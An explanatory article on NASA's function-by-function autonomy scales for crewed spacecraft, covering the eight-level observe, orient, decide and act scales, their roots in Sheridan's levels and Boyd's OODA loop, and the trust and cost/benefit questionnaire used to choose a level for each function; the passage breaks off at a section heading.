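# NASA's function-by-function autonomy scales for crewed spacecraft

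## Why did NASA need a way to decide what a spacecraft's computers should do?

NASA's function-by-function autonomy scales are a method for deciding how much of the work of flying a crewed spacecraft should go to computers. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski of the Johnson Space Center presented the first version, the Level of Autonomy Assessment Tool, in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle* (2003). Their method divides a spacecraft's work into functions, which are single tasks such as predicting propellant use or commanding an engine burn. It sorts the functions into four kinds (observing, orienting, deciding and acting) and gives each kind its own eight-level scale, from all human to all computer. It then uses a questionnaire to suggest a level for each function. A later version, the Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool (FLOAAT),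 added a five-level scale for how much of a function the spacecraft performs without help from Earth.

The engineers were building prototype flight software for a new vehicle when they found that team members had different ideas of what autonomy was and how to measure it.

### Crew, ground and software

Three parties can run a crewed spacecraft: the crew, the onboard software, and the ground, that is, the flight controllers on Earth and their computers. Dividing the work among them means deciding separately whether a human or a computer does each job and whether the job happens on the spacecraft or on Earth.

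*Methodology for Prototyping Increased Levels of Automation for Spacecraft Rendezvous Functions* (Hart, 2007), a master's thesis that followed the 2003 paper, uses a separate word for each choice. Automation means that computers perform a function without human help. Autonomy means that the crew or computers on board perform it without support from the ground. If the radio fails and the astronauts dock by hand, judging the distance by eye, the docking is completely autonomous but not automated at all. If a computer in Houston calculates the timing of an engine burn and transmits it to the spacecraft with nobody checking, the calculation is automated but not autonomous.

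Automation and manual control can both fail on the same flight. *Rendezvous Integration Complexities of NASA Human Flight Vehicles* (Goodman and Brazzel, 2009) describes the Soviet mission Soyuz T-8, which set out in April 1983 to dock with the Salyut 7 space station. The onboard system for measuring the spacecraft's position relative to the station supplied no data. The crew tried to fly the approach by hand, using a periscope and spoken cues from flight controllers, but could not control the motion well enough to dock safely.

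Goodman and Brazzel define the two terms much as Hart does and add a third, authority, which is the ability of crew and ground to take control of the vehicle's systems, in normal flight or after a failure. Their example is Orbital Express, a 2007 robotic servicing demonstration. Problems with attitude control, computers and sensors threatened the mission, but people on the ground had enough authority to re-plan it and correct the software. The highly automated spacecraft met its objectives.

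Engineers have never used "automation" and "autonomy" consistently. In *Space Station Man-Machine Automation Trade-off Analysis* (1985), Zimmerman, Bard and Feinberg of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory called a system automated if it worked within a fixed range of circumstances, and autonomous if it could also tolerate faults and adapt to change. Proud and colleagues used "autonomy" for what Hart later called automation, which is why the word is in the name of a tool that divides work only between humans and computers.

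### Why the decisions stayed on the ground

During the Apollo program, NASA had flight controllers make most of the decisions. Proud and colleagues attribute this to slow computers with too little memory, and to President Kennedy's deadline of the end of the 1960s, which left no time to improve them. People therefore decided what to do whenever a plan had to change, and astronauts asked flight controllers for help when something broke, as on Apollo 13.

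*What Made Apollo A Success*, NASA's retrospective on the program, reports that engineers had no simple rule for dividing tasks between a pilot and a machine. They usually gave tedious, repetitive jobs to the machine and let the pilot choose which source of data to believe, which control mode to use and when to switch to a backup system. As experience grew, Apollo relied more on automatic modes, and programmers reworked the software for rendezvous (bringing two spacecraft together in orbit) so that it needed far less input from the operator. Still, Hart writes that crews or controllers in Mercury, Gemini and Apollo sometimes inhibited automated functions because they did not trust them.

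Ground controllers settled most decisions long before launch, through analysis and simulation, and wrote them down as flight rules, which tell controllers and crew what to do in a given situation. According to Hart, controllers follow the rules precisely in most cases, so the rules amount to a model of how NASA intends to operate the vehicle. That makes them an obvious starting point for software meant to make the same decisions.

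The Space Shuttle might have broken the pattern because it had no public deadline, but cost was still a constraint. Proud and colleagues call the choice simple because any change in the way NASA flew would have cost too much, and onboard computers still could not do enough. Goodman's *Rendezvous and Proximity Operations of the Space Shuttle* (2005) describes a more complicated history. Design studies from 1970 and 1971 assumed that the Shuttle would be capable of autonomous rendezvous, with computers far more capable than Apollo's. In 1974 NASA still required rendezvous with little or no support from Mission Control, which called for a great deal of autonomy but rather modest automation. Astronauts were to compute the normal series of maneuvers themselves and carry them out without waiting for confirmation. If something went wrong, they could work out a new plan with inputs from checklists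 or Mission Control, but the onboard computer would not recommend what to do.

The Shuttle's onboard computers had too little capacity, so in 1976 NASA had Mission Control take over computing every burn that the Shuttle's own relative navigation could not support. The move also saved money. According to Goodman, the original version of the planning program designed for the Shuttle's computers became the basis for the software that Mission Control used for these computations.

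Engineers came to call the first part of a rendezvous the "ground-targeted phase". On most flights, the onboard computers took over calculating burns about 40 nautical miles from the target, once the Shuttle's sensors could track it, and the crew flew the last 2,000 feet or so by hand.

Designers did move some work on board the Shuttle. Its computers monitored fuel levels and life support, which the ground had handled in earlier programs. *Computers in Spaceflight*, a history of NASA's computing, gives greater autonomy as the reason. The software could also respond to many single failures with little human involvement, but Hart notes that it could not handle several failures at once. For other work, cost led NASA to rely on people. Goodman and Brazzel found that the Gemini, Apollo and Shuttle programs preferred new procedures to new hardware or software because procedures were cheaper at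 the time. Those procedures added costs later, in simulation, analysis and training. When Shuttle crews needed better displays for the final approach, NASA kept the new tools outside the certified flight computers to limit the cost. Ruiz and Hart, introducing the Orion capsule that was to replace the Shuttle, describe all earlier orbital operations as heavily reliant on ground support and on crews who monitored and reconfigured their vehicles by hand.

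The International Space Station shows a different way for automation to fail. Designers intended it to have more automation than earlier vehicles because it had to operate continuously, and many of its subsystems do run automatically in normal conditions. But much of the automation proved difficult and costly to modify when operations changed. By the time Hart wrote, operators had disabled many functions or worked around them.

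Soviet spacecraft, by contrast, regularly docked automatically with the Salyut stations by the 1980s, and crews took over when equipment failed. After the failure of Soyuz T-8 and a successful manual docking with the disabled Salyut 7 in 1985, Soviet engineers improved both the automatic and manual systems, adding a forward-looking window, a second set of hand controllers and a laser rangefinder. Goodman and Brazzel considered this a sound balance because either system could rescue a mission when the other failed. The Soviet experience also suggests that NASA's low levels of automation were due partly to its budgets and habits, not only to the limits of the technology at the time.

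### The Orbital Space Plane and SMART

NASA had to decide what a spacecraft's computers should do when it planned the Orbital Space Plane, a small craft meant to carry people to and from the space station. The agency had struggled since the 1980s to develop a new launch system, according to background notes for a House Committee on Science hearing, *NASA's Integrated Space Transportation Plan and Orbital Space Plane Program* (2003). NASA's *Orbital Space Plane (OSP) Level I Requirements Program Interpretation Document* (2003) required the system to be able to rescue at least four people from the station by 2010 and to carry at least four there and back by 2012. It would launch at first on an expendable rocket. It also had to take less time than the Shuttle to prepare and fly a mission, at the lowest cost over its whole life. The need to save money on operations gave the program a reason to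 consider how many people worked in its control rooms.

More detailed requirements, which SpaceRef published, called for a craft that could fly and dock autonomously but still let the crew take manual control. Both abilities would help if the station were empty. The planned missions included sending an uncrewed rescue vehicle to the station. Shuttle operations had not prepared NASA for a craft that, as Proud and colleagues explain, would in some contingencies have to launch, rendezvous and land without human intervention.

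Their team was developing a prototype called SMART (Spacecraft Mission Assessment and Re-planning Tool) that could manage such flights. Software of this type monitors the flight, develops options when the plan no longer fits, chooses among them and sends the commands. Two of the three authors came from the directorate that ran missions, so they were proposing to give software parts of their own profession's work. One of them, Mrozinski, was a Shuttle ascent flight controller.

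Proud and colleagues gave three answers to the many people who doubted the need because they thought astronauts and ground controllers could handle a few short flights a year. First, some decisions that keep a crew alive must be made in a fraction of a second, when a computer may be faster and safer. Second, the rescue vehicle had to be able to fly empty. Third, existing spacecraft already had some automation, contrary to what the doubters assumed. The second answer is the strongest because it was a program requirement, not a matter of opinion. But it shows only that some functions must be able to run without people, not how far to automate the others or how much to leave to astronauts when they are on board.

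The question the team heard most was how autonomous the system should be. More automation takes more money and time to design but, if it works, improves safety and efficiency later. Designers have to choose how much to automate before there is anything to test. Proud and colleagues searched the literature up to 2002 and found little help. Researchers were mostly measuring how intelligent a finished machine was, using obstacle courses for mobile robots, strategy games for reasoning programs, and the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person. They also assumed that the goal for every system was to operate without any human intervention.

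The SMART team in Houston may have overlooked a 1985 study from NASA's own Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which offered a method for dividing work between people and machines when designing the future space station. Zimmerman and colleagues listed crew tasks from the records of the Shuttle and of Skylab, NASA's first space station, and estimated the cost of automating likely candidates. Experts would weigh that cost against crew hours saved and hours of exposure to hazards, and an optimization would pick the best combination of choices under a cost target. The study began from the premise that total automation might be feasible but not economical, which is close to what the SMART team concluded 18 years later. However, its worked example covered only a storage battery, and its mathematics marked each function as 1 if automated and 0 if not. It had no separate value for a computer that recommends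 an action and waits for approval, the kind of arrangement the SMART team needed to describe.

### From Sheridan's scale to Boyd's loop

To define levels of automation between none and full, the team began with the engineer Thomas Sheridan's 1992 book *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control*, which contains a scale of ten degrees of automation. Many of Sheridan's examples concern telerobotics, in which an operator commands a distant machine, so they fit a flight controller in Houston better than an astronaut. The team valued the book most for its account of what makes people trust a machine, including the machine's reliability, robustness and familiarity.

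| Level | What the computer does | What the level is about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does the whole task | Lower bound |
| 2 | Lists every possible action | Deciding |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Deciding |
| 4 | Recommends a single action | Deciding |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the human approves | Executing |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time | Executing |
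| 7 | Acts, and always tells the human afterwards | Executing |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the human only on request | Executing |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to tell the human | Executing |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human | Upper bound |

The right-hand column shows how Proud and colleagues interpreted the scale. Levels 2 to 4 concern who makes the decision and levels 5 to 9 concern how to carry it out, so moving from level 4 to level 5 changes what the scale measures.

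A launch emergency shows the problem. When the Shuttle lost an engine during launch, people chose which abort to fly, with the help of a program that predicted which aborts were still possible. On a new vehicle, people might keep that choice while the computer flies the chosen abort at once and reports afterwards. The choosing would be near level 2 or 3 and the flying at level 7. No single level fits both tasks, and an average would be wrong for each. The scale also leaves out predicting which aborts are possible, because it starts only once there are actions to list, even though watching and predicting make up a large part of a flight manager's work.

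The SMART team looked for earlier work that separated deciding from executing, and found a paper that Sheridan himself had co-written. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of any human or machine into four stages: information acquisition (sensing, monitoring and bringing data to someone's attention), information analysis (processing and prediction), decision and action selection (making choices), and action implementation (carrying them out). A system can be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another. The team's analysis of its own functions had produced nearly the same list: monitor, analyze, decide and act.

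That agreement led the engineers to look for other four-part schemes, and they chose the OODA loop, which Colonel John Boyd conceived in the 1970s as a strategy for fighter pilots. A pilot observes, orients (works out what the observations mean and what options they leave), decides and acts, then repeats the cycle. The military used the model to find ways of disrupting an enemy's decisions. Proud and colleagues saw the 2000 model as describing how a computer reaches a decision, and Boyd's as describing only how a human does. Hart thought the human model suited a spacecraft because the new system was supposed to mimic decisions that teams of controllers, crew and computers already made.

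The engineers gave two further reasons for preferring Boyd's terms. The first was feedback, since a decision can lead to a new observation instead of an action. For example, software that predicts a propellant shortage might decide only that it needs better tracking data, and send no command to the engines. The second was implicit control, Boyd's idea of guidance that runs in the background without a fresh decision each time. Its exact counterpart on a spacecraft is the guidance, navigation and control software, which keeps flying the programmed trajectory until a human or an automated manager commands a change. Proud and colleagues point out that SMART would never have to act on a normal flight. It would complete the whole loop only when it observed or predicted a departure from the plan.

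Feedback and implicit control both describe a flight manager well, but they are a weak reason to prefer Boyd's four steps to the four stages of the 2000 model. Those stages don't rule out feedback, and the team's scales don't rate feedback or implicit control separately. Boyd's loop mostly gave the team a vocabulary and a picture of SMART as a supervisor that stays out of the way. The practical benefit came from dividing functions into four kinds, which let the team write a separate eight-level scale for each.

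## How do the eight-level scales work?

Each of the four scales covers a different kind of work and runs from level 1, where humans do all of it, to level 8, where the computer does. Observing means gathering, monitoring and filtering data. Orienting means analyzing the data, predicting trends and interpreting the results to produce a list of options. Deciding means ranking the options, and acting means carrying out the chosen option or having the authority to do so.

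The table paraphrases the scales that Proud and colleagues published in 2003. In the table, a party that NASA calls "prime" leads or produces the result that counts, while a party that NASA calls a "shadow" backs up the other, ready to step in if something goes wrong.

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human alone gathers and monitors all data | Human does all analysis, prediction and interpretation | Human does all the ranking without the computer | Only the human can carry out the decision |
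| 2 | Human leads; computer backs up in emergencies | Human leads analysis and prediction, and interprets; computer backs up | Human does all the ranking but can use the computer as a tool | Human leads; computer backs up |
| 3 | Computer gathers and shows all data, unfiltered and unranked; human is still the main monitor | Computer leads analysis and prediction; human backs up, and interprets | Both rank the options; the human's ranking counts | Computer acts after the human approves; human backs up |
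| 4 | Computer gathers and shows all data, and highlights what is relevant | Computer analyzes and predicts; human interprets | Both rank the options; the computer's ranking counts | Computer acts unless the human vetoes within a preset time; human backs up |
| 5 | Computer gathers data and shows only a filtered selection, unranked | Computer also interprets; human backs up the interpretation | Computer ranks alone and shows all results, with reasons | Computer acts unless the human vetoes within a time that depends on the situation; human backs up |
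| 6 | Computer gathers, filters and ranks the data it shows | Computer analyzes, predicts and interprets, and shows all results | Computer ranks alone and shows a shortlist, with reasons | Computer acts and tells the human, who backs up and can override afterwards |
| 7 | Computer does the same but shows only a sign that the program is running | Computer shows its result only if the result fits programmed conditions | Computer ranks alone and shows a shortlist, without reasons | Computer acts and tells the human only if the situation requires it; human backs up and can override afterwards |
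| 8 | Computer shows nothing | Computer does not show its result | Computer does not show its ranking | Computer acts and allows no human intervention |

Designers can use the scales to describe an existing function or to propose a level for a new one. Proud and colleagues advise them to read the whole scale before choosing a level, because each entry makes sense only when compared with the ones next to it. For instance, comparing Observe 5 with Observe 4 shows that "filtered" means the human can no longer see everything.

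### The three bands

Proud and colleagues group the levels into three bands. At levels 1 and 2, the human is primary and the computer secondary. At levels 3 to 5, the computer does the work together with a human. At levels 6 to 8, the computer works independently, and the human has less access to information and less power to override it as the level rises. Hart describes the same bands for FLOAAT, the later version of the tool.

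The bands are only a rough guide and fit some scales better than others. Decide 5 is in the middle band, but the human no longer ranks anything and can only read what the computer produces. Act 4 and Act 5 are also in the middle band, although the computer can act without human input at either level. For example, the engines fire if the whole crew is asleep when the time for a veto runs out. The sharpest break on the Act scale is therefore between levels 3 and 4, within the middle band.

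### Who ranks the options

At Decide 3 and Decide 4, the human and the computer each produce a ranking. The levels differ only in whose ranking prevails when the two disagree. Both could use identical software and displays, so NASA could in principle move a function from level 3 to level 4 by rewriting a flight rule. Decide 5 is a bigger change because the human stops making a separate ranking, which removes an independent check on the computer.

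Hart's work on rendezvous gives a real example of the lower half of the scale. Before each burn, Shuttle flight controllers worked out how long the crew could delay it. A controller ran a trajectory program for delays of one, two and three minutes, marked the results on a plot by hand, and judged which delay would take the Shuttle past a limit on its position relative to the space station. Hart rates this as Decide 2 because the computer is only a tool. At Decide 4, the software itself searches for the longest acceptable delay. Its answer stands unless someone overrides it, and the controller still makes the calculation as a backup.

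Another function shows that a single rating can be hard to give. Hart wanted software to judge, at Decide 4, whether the spacecraft's predicted position was good enough to begin the final approach. The prototype could score how serious a position error was, but a person still had to estimate the accuracy of the navigation data and judge how much the score mattered when the crew might be busy with something else. Hart rated the scoring 4 and the whole function 2. A designer who had listed the scoring as a separate function would have recorded a 4.

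A computer that ranks the options alone at Decide 5 may still have to wait for a human's approval at Act 3.

### Approval, veto and override

If the human doesn't respond, the computer takes no action at Act 3 but goes ahead at Act 4 and Act 5. These two veto levels differ only in the time limit, which is preset at Act 4 and adjusted to the situation at Act 5. *System Design Considerations for Human-Automation Function Allocation During Lunar Landing* (Chua, 2013) condenses the NASA table and describes both levels in the same words. But the difference matters in flight, since a wait that suits a routine burn could be far too long when an engine is failing.

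At level 6 of the Act scale, the human can object only after the computer has acted. This is more useful for some functions than for others, but the scale doesn't distinguish between them. An astronaut can reopen a valve that the computer has closed, but can only counteract an engine burn with another burn, which uses more propellant.

At Act 7 the human can still override the computer, but the computer reports what it has done only when the situation calls for it. A crew might therefore be able to reverse an action without knowing that it has happened. At Act 8 the human can no longer override the computer.

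### What the human sees

From level 5 upward, the levels of the Observe scale differ mostly in what the computer displays to the human. At Observe 5, the human sees only filtered data and cannot tell if the filter wrongly removed something. At Observe 6, the computer also ranks the filtered data by importance. At Observe 7, the human sees only an indicator that the program is running, and at Observe 8 the computer displays nothing.

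On the Orient scale, the computer takes over interpretation at level 5, and a human follows its reasoning as a backup. At level 6, the human has no backup role but still sees all the results. At level 7, the computer shows the human a result only under conditions that programmers have set. At level 8, it doesn't show the human any results, although it can still send them to other software.

The level chosen on one scale affects the others. If the computer collects tracking data at Observe 8, astronauts cannot analyze that data themselves at Orient 1 unless another function displays it. Designers use the tool to rate one function at a time, so they have to catch such mismatches when they combine the functions.

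### What changed from Sheridan's scale

The Act scale draws most heavily on Sheridan's ten levels. The two scales are worded similarly enough to compare level by level, although Proud and colleagues did not publish such a comparison.

| Act level | Nearest Sheridan level | What NASA changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | Merged them, since the human carries out the action in all four |
| 2 | None | Added the computer as a backup |
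| 3 | 5 (acts on approval) | Added the human as a backup |
| 4 | 6 (acts unless vetoed) | Specified a preset time limit |
| 5 | 6 (acts unless vetoed) | Specified a time limit that depends on the situation |
| 6 | 7 (acts, then always informs) | Added the power to override afterwards |
| 7 | 9 (acts, and itself determines whether to inform) | Tied informing to the situation and added the power to override afterwards |
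| 8 | 10 (acts alone, ignoring the human) | Little |

Sheridan's levels 2 to 4 have no place on a scale about acting, so NASA moved their work to Orient and Decide.

Most of the additions to Sheridan's levels concern who takes over when something fails. His levels describe how a human and a computer share a task that is going normally, but at levels 2 to 7 of the Act scale, one always stands by to take over from the other. This suits spaceflight because crews and controllers train mostly for failures.

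Sheridan's level 8, where the computer acts and tells the human only on request, has no counterpart on NASA's scale. There, the computer either reports an action without being asked or, at the top level, allows no interaction.

### An invented example: avoiding debris

Suppose that a crewed spacecraft in Earth orbit has to avoid a piece of debris while it is out of contact with the ground. The situation, the times and the ratings here are fictional. Designers have split the job into four functions and given each a different level:

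- **Observe 6** for tracking nearby objects
- **Orient 4** for predicting a close approach and working out possible burns
- **Decide 3** for ranking the burns
- **Act 5** for firing the engines

The Orient rating is at least realistic. The SMART team used its questionnaire to rate two debris functions that it classed as Orient. Evaluating the risk of a close approach scored 4.00, and assessing an avoidance maneuver scored 3.88.

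| Minutes before closest approach | Computer | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Discards objects that cannot come close and puts one fragment at the top of the list | Reads the list |
| 55 | Predicts that the fragment will pass within 300 meters; calculates the effect of an early burn, a late burn and no burn | Considers how old the tracking data is and concludes that the danger is real |
| 45 | Ranks the early burn first because it needs less propellant | Ranks the late burn first because new tracking data will arrive before it; the crew's ranking counts |
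| 40 | Schedules the late burn for minute 20 and allows a veto until minute 21 | Prepares for the burn |
| 25 | Receives the new data and predicts a miss of 250 meters | Confirms that the burn is still necessary and lets the countdown run |
| 20 | Fires the engines | Watches, ready to take over if an engine stops early |
| 15 | Predicts a miss of 2 kilometers | Checks the new prediction |

Changing any one rating would change what happens in this scenario. At Decide 4, the spacecraft would have followed the computer's ranking and made the early burn without waiting for better data, unless the crew overrode it. At Act 3, the crew would have had to approve the burn, so if a cabin leak had distracted the crew at minute 21, the engines would not have fired.

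If the fragment had appeared only four minutes before its closest approach, it would have passed before a computer at Act 4, with a preset wait of ten minutes, was allowed to move the spacecraft. At Act 5, the computer could have cut the time for a veto to 20 seconds. At Act 6, it would have fired at once and told the crew afterwards.

### Why the four numbers should not be averaged

The average of the four ratings is 4.5. Swapping the ratings for Observe and Decide leaves the average unchanged but gives the crew a very different job. The astronauts now search unfiltered tracking data for the fragment, while the computer ranks the burns alone and shows them a shortlist. Under the original ratings, the crew could save their attention for choosing between burns instead of spending it on the data.

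Proud and colleagues say that they kept the size of the step from one level to the next roughly consistent across the four scales. They also warn that a 5 for acting does not have the same costs, training requirements or other assumptions as a 5 for orienting. Both statements can be true if each step moves about the same amount of responsibility to the computer, but what is needed to move it differs between scales. The team does not describe measuring the steps, so even the claim of consistency rests on its judgment.

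The warning comes without an example, but the debris case can illustrate it. For Orient 5, programmers would have to write software that interprets a predicted close approach, and astronauts would need enough training to notice a poor interpretation. If the software is wrong, someone can still catch the mistake before the spacecraft moves. For Act 5, the software would need a connection to the engines and a timer that adjusts to the situation, and the crew would need a reliable way to stop the countdown. Engineers would have to test that the software never fires the engines by mistake, and the crew would have to practice vetoing under time pressure. A mistake at this stage would waste propellant and could push the spacecraft toward the debris.

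Chua objects that two systems at the same level of automation can work very differently. A veto period of ten seconds and one of ten minutes could both be Act 5, but the first requires an astronaut at the controls and the second allows time for a discussion. The number is useful for looking up the description in the table, but not as a quantity.

### Should a more independent computer show less?

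Near the top of the scales, the computer takes on almost no new work. It gathers, filters and ranks data at Observe 6, 7 and 8, and only the display changes. Orient 6 to 8 are nearly the same. On the Decide scale, the computer already ranks the options by itself at level 5. Level 6 shows the human only a shortlist, level 7 leaves out the reasons, and level 8 hides the ranking. The Act scale is the only one that takes away more than information, because at the top level the human can no longer override the computer.

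Software that ranks all the options without human help and explains all its results cannot rate higher than Decide 5, but its designers could raise it to Decide 8 by switching off the display.

There is a reasonable case for building the scales this way. Reading takes attention, so a person who must read every result has not really handed the function over. If the scales are meant to measure how far a computer relieves people of a task, the reading they still have to do should count. In a similar example from the team's questionnaire, a computer that shows only relevant data lets a human analyze that data more often or track more measurements. Many functions also only produce inputs for other functions. Nobody needs to see every step of a trajectory calculation, and during launch there may be no time to read anything.

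Research on aviation supports the worry about attention. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman, whose work NASA helped to fund, criticized silent automation, but his paper *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) also gives the overuse of alarms as a good example of how not to inform people. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) describes a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues. One finding was that too many alerts can obscure the cues a flight crew needs to work out what its automation is doing wrong.

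One argument against quiet automation is that it can hide a problem from the crew until the system can no longer handle it. In 1985, an outer engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. According to Norman, the autopilot compensated for the pull to one side until it no longer could. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it. In NASA's terms, the autopilot was working near the top of the Act scale, correcting the flight path without reporting that the corrections were growing.

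Norman suggests imagining that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. For the captain, the flying would have been just as automatic. But a first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the crew would have started looking for the reason. The first officer can therefore work as independently as the autopilot while still keeping the crew informed. It is hard to describe such a colleague using the levels above 6 on NASA's scales.

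Hidden results also make it harder to use the override that the scales keep at Act 6 and 7, because a person has to notice that something looks wrong before deciding whether to override. In an example from the questionnaire, a program for assessing landing sites returns 15 when the human expects 0.8. Proud and colleagues think the human would probably understand enough to override it. At Orient 8, neither the astronauts nor the flight controllers in Houston would see the 15, since the 2003 scales count both as "human".

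The year before NASA's engineers presented their scales, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued in *How to make automated systems team players* that designers must build two properties into automated systems from the beginning. People need to be able to see what the system is doing and will do next, and they need to be able to redirect it easily. The top band of NASA's scales reduces both. The re-analysis that Woods presented also found that automation can change its configuration without the crew noticing, or communicate the change poorly, which is a practical reason to worry about this reduction.

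In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments that varied how much people could see of an automated system's workings. Seeing more tended to improve people's situation awareness and performance without adding to their mental workload, at least when they were supervising the system or responding to its proposals. The results varied with the task and the display, and none of the experiments concerned spaceflight. But Woods reports a study in which explanations from an AI system did not improve how well people and machine performed together.

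People can also miss what a display shows. In another of Norman's cases, an airliner was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot compensated by turning the control wheel in plain view of the pilots. They noticed the wheel only after the second officer pointed out a strange fuel reading. Norman wanted automation to comment on such changes as a good colleague would, but admitted that designers did not yet know how to do this.

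On balance, the argument about attention justifies filtering, ranking and reporting by exception, which cover most of what happens up to level 7. It is a much weaker reason for level 8, because information that appears only on request takes no attention until somebody asks for it. Sheridan's level 8 described this arrangement, but NASA left it out. A separate rating for what people can see would have solved the problem more neatly. Shneiderman (2020) takes a related view of control in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that designers can aim for high levels of both human control and automation.

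Without a separate rating, designers using the 2003 scales would do best to reserve level 8 for results that only other software uses or that no human could act on in time. Avoiding debris with an hour's warning meets neither condition. If all four functions were at level 8, the astronauts would first learn of the debris when they felt the engines fire.

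## How does the questionnaire choose a level for each function?

Proud and colleagues first break the system into functions and sort these into the four OODA categories. Designers who know a function then fill in its questionnaire, answering most questions on a five-point scale from low to high. A spreadsheet turns their answers into two numbers. The trust limit is the highest level at which people would trust the function, and the cost/benefit limit is the level with the best ratio of cost to benefit. The team takes the lower number and looks it up on the eight-level scale for the function's category.

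Sorting the functions into categories takes judgment, and it affects the result because the spreadsheet uses a different baseline for each category. For SMART, the prototype flight manager, the team split an emergency escape from the launch pad neatly into monitoring, evaluation, decision and execution. Other functions were harder to place. The team listed "Evaluate Abort Coverage" under Decide and "Continuous Abort Coverage Evaluation" under Orient, although from their names, both seem to check whether the spacecraft could abort safely.

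### The test pilots' scale

People disagree about how far to trust a computer, and no instrument can resolve the disagreement. The team therefore looked to aircraft testing, where a test pilot's opinion can decide whether a new design succeeds. Pilots give that opinion on a ten-point scale that Cooper and Harper set out in *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (1969).

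After flying a specified task, a pilot answers up to three yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the aircraft is controllable. If it isn't, it gets a 10, the worst rating. The second is whether the pilot can perform adequately with a tolerable workload, and a no means a rating of 7 to 9. The third is whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. A no means 4 to 6, and a yes means 1 to 3. The pilot then picks the description within that group that fits best. A 4, for example, means the aircraft has minor but annoying deficiencies and the pilot has to make a moderate effort to compensate for them.

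Cooper and Harper relied on pilots' opinions because measurements can be misleading. A good pilot can often fly a poor aircraft as precisely as a good aircraft by working harder, so the measurements may look the same even when the pilot has no attention left for anything else.

NASA's engineers borrowed the idea of giving expert opinion a structure, but their tool differs in two ways. Test pilots rate an aircraft or simulator they have just flown, whereas SMART's designers were rating functions that mostly did not exist yet. Test pilots also choose a description, and the number is only shorthand for it. With NASA's questionnaire, a spreadsheet calculates a number from people's answers, and the team then looks up the description of that level. The respondents never choose between the eight descriptions themselves, so the tool depends on the calculation giving the right number.

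### Why one score became two

The first version of the tool combined all the answers into a single level. Proud and colleagues came to see this as a major flaw because it mixed up two reasons for limiting automation, lack of trust and cost. It doesn't matter how clever or economical a function is if people don't trust it, and fully automating a function may cost more than it is worth even if people would trust a computer with all of it.

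The engineers split the questionnaire in two and adopted a simple rule:

recommended level = the lower of the trust limit and the cost/benefit limit

Under this rule, strength in either trust or value cannot make up for weakness in the other. Only raising the lower limit will change the recommendation, so designers can see where to direct their effort. The team expected to repeat the process during design, prototyping and testing as training built up trust or costs fell.

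### The questions about trust

The paper describes a questionnaire of 35 questions, but the printed sample, which covers Decide functions, has 33, including 19 about trust. The team worded some questions so that an answer of "high" favors automation and others so that it counts against automation, which makes it harder for people to steer toward the result they want.

The first questions are whether developers can design the function for every possible situation before the deadline, whether programmers can then write the software in time, and how much effort each job will take. A new or difficult function gets a low rating for ability. Turning flight rules into software gets a medium rating for effort because, although the individual if-then statements may be simple, there are many to write in the time allowed, and some of the rules did not exist yet.

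Robustness concerns situations that nobody planned for. Software that cannot find an answer should at least report this, preferably with an explanation, and keep the crew safe in the meantime. Flight controllers may have time to find a solution themselves in orbit, but they may not during launch, so developers have to anticipate more of what could go wrong during launch. This is harder to do, which lowers the trust limit.

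Other questions concern how much of the function computers have already performed on crewed spacecraft and whether people have ever performed it in flight without a computer's help. Predicting which aborts are available gets a low rating on the second question because people on the Shuttle program could not do it fast enough unaided.

People also have to understand a function well enough to know when to override it, and then have a better answer of their own. If-then rules rate high for understandability and neural networks rate low. A related question, which the team called "art vs. science", is how much a human has to guess what the computer "really meant". In the team's example, data show that an engine will shut down in 20 seconds, and the computer recommends an emergency landing at Morón in Spain. A human knows that the engine will keep producing thrust for those 20 seconds and that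 secondary engines will then ignite, so the spacecraft should head for Zaragoza. The computer reaches the same conclusion only after the engine has stopped.

An unfamiliar display can also reduce trust. Crews and controllers were used to basing abort decisions on velocity. A program called SAFM instead gave each landing site a single number to compare with 1, and its users never came to trust it.

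Several questions deal with training and verification. Choosing an abort without a computer takes a lot of training, while monitoring engine pressure takes little. Because winds are unpredictable, software that adapts a trajectory to them on launch day would have to work correctly in many test cases before anyone trusted it to run alone.

Two questions can directly restrict the level. One is whether a human must be able to override the function. If so, the tool limits the function to levels that allow an override. The other is whether the same inputs always produce the same output. If they don't, the function cannot be highly automated. Software that reports "unconverged" after a set time still passes this test, because that is a definite answer.

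### The questions about cost and benefit

The remaining 14 questions concern whether automation is worth the cost. Time is one of the most important factors. Shutting down an engine that is about to fail catastrophically requires a split-second decision, which favors a computer. Planning which way the spacecraft will point in orbit can often wait for a person.

A lack of time therefore affects the two limits in opposite ways, which a single score would have hidden. It makes automation more valuable but also harder to trust, because nobody can step in when the software encounters something unexpected.

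Respondents also rate how critical the function is to vehicle and crew safety. The team grouped these questions with the benefits, presumably because automation is worth more when it prevents a disaster. But a software error in a critical function could also kill people, and none of the trust questions directly covers how much harm such an error would do.

The cost questions cover the amount of code, the time needed to design and write it, the testing, and the skill of the programmers. Up to 1,000 lines of code counts as low and more than 100,000 as high. The team called these boundaries arbitrary and based them on a few conversations with colleagues. For programming time, a tenth of the time available is low, half is medium and all of it is high.

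Some functions are worth automating because doing so helps people or other software. For instance, a person could predict the high and low points of an orbit, but a program that plans a return to Earth at any moment might need the prediction without waiting for anyone. Automation can also reduce mental workload and boredom. Watching a number in case it crosses a limit is dull, and bored people make more mistakes.

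The trust and cost/benefit limits are less independent than the minimum rule implies, because a function that is hard to program or verify loses points on both. When both limits are low, they may therefore reflect the same problem, and solving it could raise both.

### How the answers become a score

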